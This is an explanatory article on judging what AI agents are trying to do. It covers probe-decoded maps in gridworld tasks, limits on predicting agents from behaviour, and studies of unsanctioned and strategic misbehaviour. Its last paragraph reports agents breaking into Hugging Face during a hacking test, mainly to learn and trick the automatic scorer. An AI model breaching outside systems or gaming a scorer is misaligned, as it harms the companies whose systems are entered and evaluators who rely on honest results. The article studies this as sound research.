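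Another set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included a fairly long explanation of how keys open doors and an emphatic instruction to pick up the key first. The agent was mostly pursuing the goal square, but a definition based only on the goal stated in an agent's instructions would miss the key's influence on its behaviour.

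In a third design, two routes were equally short and one of them passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. To tell how much the key attracted it, we would need to know how often it took the same route when the key wasn't there. The agent reached the goal slightly less often when the key was there (71.4 per cent) than when it wasn't (75.5 per cent), but with about 100 pairs of runs, the difference could easily be chance.

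### Maps decoded from activations

To find out how the agent represented a grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model generated any reasoning. The probe took these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell held a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. They repeated this for every cell to produce a map.

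The maps were about 70 per cent accurate overall, and up to 75.7 per cent accurate for 11 × 11 grids. A simpler, linear probe was only 39.1 per cent accurate at that size. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids, but the maps were much less accurate for walls.

The accuracy figure would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the score of a probe that sees only the coordinates and grid size. If a wall surrounds an 11 × 11 grid, as in the prompt's example, the border takes up 40 of the 121 cells, and such a probe could get those right without any activations.

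A model can also represent where the goal square is without having the goal of reaching it. The prompt gives the square's position, and a model told to avoid the square would need that information just as much. Repeating the experiment with an instruction to avoid the square would show which parts of the activations depend on what the agent is supposed to do.

The activations changed after the model had reasoned about its move. Map accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. That probe also predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would succeed in only 0.1 per cent, but this baseline is easy to beat because an agent heading for a distant square often makes the same move several times in a row.

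### How many mistakes the maps explain

Suppose the goal is three squares to the agent's right with a wall in between, and the shortest route goes up and around. The agent moves right. If the decoded map lacks the wall, moving right is best on that map, so the mistake fits what the agent seems to believe.

Arghal and colleagues found that, on average over the five grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the agent's wrong moves were correct on the decoded map. They concluded that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of its failures. The percentage was lowest, at 37.4 per cent, in the most maze-like grids, where the agent made the most mistakes.

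To interpret the 57.9 per cent, we need to know how often a wrong move would look right on a map unrelated to the agent's beliefs. One or two of the four possible moves are usually best on any map, so some mistakes will match by chance. The missing walls make this more likely, because the best move on a map with few walls is usually to head straight for the goal, which is also a natural mistake in a maze. The agent's move in the example would look right on any map without that wall, whether or not the agent had overlooked the wall.

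A suitable baseline would start from the true grid, delete walls at random as often as the probe misses them, and move the agent and the goal about as far as the probe misplaces them. The decoded maps explain almost nothing if 55 per cent of the wrong moves look right on these damaged maps, but a good deal if only 25 per cent do.

Other results from the experiment give some reason to doubt that the decoded map showed what the agent believed. If it did, we would expect the agent's moves to fit the decoded map better than the true grid, but they fitted the true grid at least slightly better for every grid size. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6 per cent were right on the true grid for the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent for the largest, so the error was often in the map rather than the move.

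Arghal and colleagues offer the reasonable explanation that the model may represent positions only vaguely, so picking the single most likely square for the agent and for the goal discards information. When they accepted moves that suited any of the three, five or ten most likely positions, the decoded maps fitted the agent's behaviour better than the true grid did. But accepting more positions makes more moves count as right, regardless of what the agent believes, so this result also needs a baseline.

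### Whether the agent uses the map

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. The usual check is to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes, as with the circled symbol that guided the maze robot.

Arghal and colleagues tried this with activation patching. They ran the model on two grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once always did. Copying had no effect in 144 control cases where both grids required the same move, so it didn't simply disrupt the model.

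They suggest that the relevant information is spread over many layers, which would explain the failures, because the unchanged layers would still carry the original grid. But replacing the activations in every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other grid as input, so the successful trials show that the model responds to the grid it receives, which its accuracy had already shown.

The patching also used only cases where the agent had chosen a best move in both grids, so it couldn't show why the agent makes mistakes. It is still unproved that the decoded map, with its missing walls, causes the wrong moves. A direct test would be to edit a missing wall back into the activations and see whether the agent then goes around it. Arghal and colleagues describe establishing a causal link as an open challenge.

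### What behaviour alone can't settle

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that there are limits to how far watching the system for longer can resolve these difficulties, even under assumptions that help the observer. They assume that an AI system acts on some model of causes and effects, always chooses what it expects to work best, and knows the effects of its actions in its present surroundings. They also assume at first that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve.

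In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It has learned exactly how often each one works.

| Patients | Share of all patients | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure | 40% | Half | All |
| Poor blood pressure | 60% | A third | A third |

Now suppose that all the patients also take a drug that gives them good blood pressure. Treatment B, which seems the obvious choice, might not be the right one, because nobody has seen how the 60 per cent with naturally poor blood pressure would respond to either treatment once the drug had improved it. They might respond like the other patients, or something else about them, which also caused their poor blood pressure, might make B useless.

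The 40 per cent contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's overall advantage over A in success rate. The other 60 per cent could contribute anything from −0.6 to +0.6. The AI might therefore expect B's overall advantage to be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so we can't tell from its past behaviour which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the same records perfectly. In one, B would now work for 80 per cent of patients and A for 20 per cent. In the other, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent.

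In this example, their general condition for being certain that the AI will reject A is

P_B(good, works) − P_A(good, works) > 1 − P(good)

The left side is B's advantage among patients whose blood pressure was already good, as a share of all patients. The right side is the share of patients whose response nobody has seen. Here the left side is 0.2, which is less than the 0.6 on the right. If 80 per cent of patients had started with good blood pressure and the treatments worked as often as before, the left side would be 0.4 and the right side 0.2, and we could be sure that the AI would choose B.

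Observing the system in more environments can narrow the range. But if we know only that some part of the environment will change, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action.

The guarantee is weaker when we don't know the AI's goal. Suppose the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' test in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the test says a patient is well. The guaranteed minimum for B's advantage, measured by the AI's own standard, falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we can't assume any connection between the two standards, it falls to −1, which is no constraint, so we can't use past success by the doctors' standard to predict what the AI will do.

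These theorems concern what can be inferred with certainty. Someone who thinks simple explanations are more likely to be true could still bet on treatment B, and might usually be right. Orseau, McGill and Legg's method makes predictions of this kind. The theorems show that such predictions need an assumption beyond the behaviour, whether about simplicity, training or the system's internal workings.

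They also assume that the system has a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports this for capable systems, arguing that an agent that can achieve long-term goals, even if it often fails, must have learned a very accurate world model. An agent with shorter-term goals can manage with a much less accurate one. This gives researchers some reason to look for world models inside capable agents, though finding one wouldn't by itself show what the agent's goals are.

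### Tests on newer models

The eight models in the block experiment are old by 2026 standards, and GPT-OSS-20B is small. A more capable model may measure blocks and read mazes better, but its goals may be no easier to identify. Arghal and colleagues tried the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking on grids that were partly hidden until the agent explored them. It retraced its steps unnecessarily and headed for dead ends it had already seen. They couldn't easily tell whether this came from inability or from weak pursuit of the goal, so they kept to fully visible grids.

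*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had newer models play Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Across 946 written plans, Gemini explicitly mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its plans, Claude in 3.1 per cent and GPT-5.1 in 0.4 per cent. Across all the models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns.

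However, whether a model mentions a goal is poor evidence of whether it is pursuing that goal. A chess player who never writes "I want checkmate" may still be trying to get it. The gain in territory is also hard to interpret, because Gemini wrote about the objective more often when it already held more territory, and a strong position may make further gains easier. Interpreting the gain would require comparing turns from similar positions, and preferably adjusting for each model's skill, as the block experiment did.

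In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) instead measured how changes to the environment affected unsanctioned behaviour. They tested 23 language models in 11 environments, varying six strategic features and six non-strategic ones. If the models misbehaved purely as a means to some end, the strategic features should matter far more. The two kinds explained the behaviour about equally well, and strategic features didn't become more or less influential in more capable models. There was some evidence, though, that models are becoming more sensitive to conflicts between goals. These results suggest that strategy plays some part in the misbehaviour, but that the models aren't consistent schemers.

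In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. It based this on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reported that the most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn about the scorer in order to trick it, though some were looking for solutions to particular tasks. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible, which also fits METR's conclusion. But METR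 had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents that it called often unreliable, and it did not investigate whether OpenAI's agents would have behaved differently in other circumstances.
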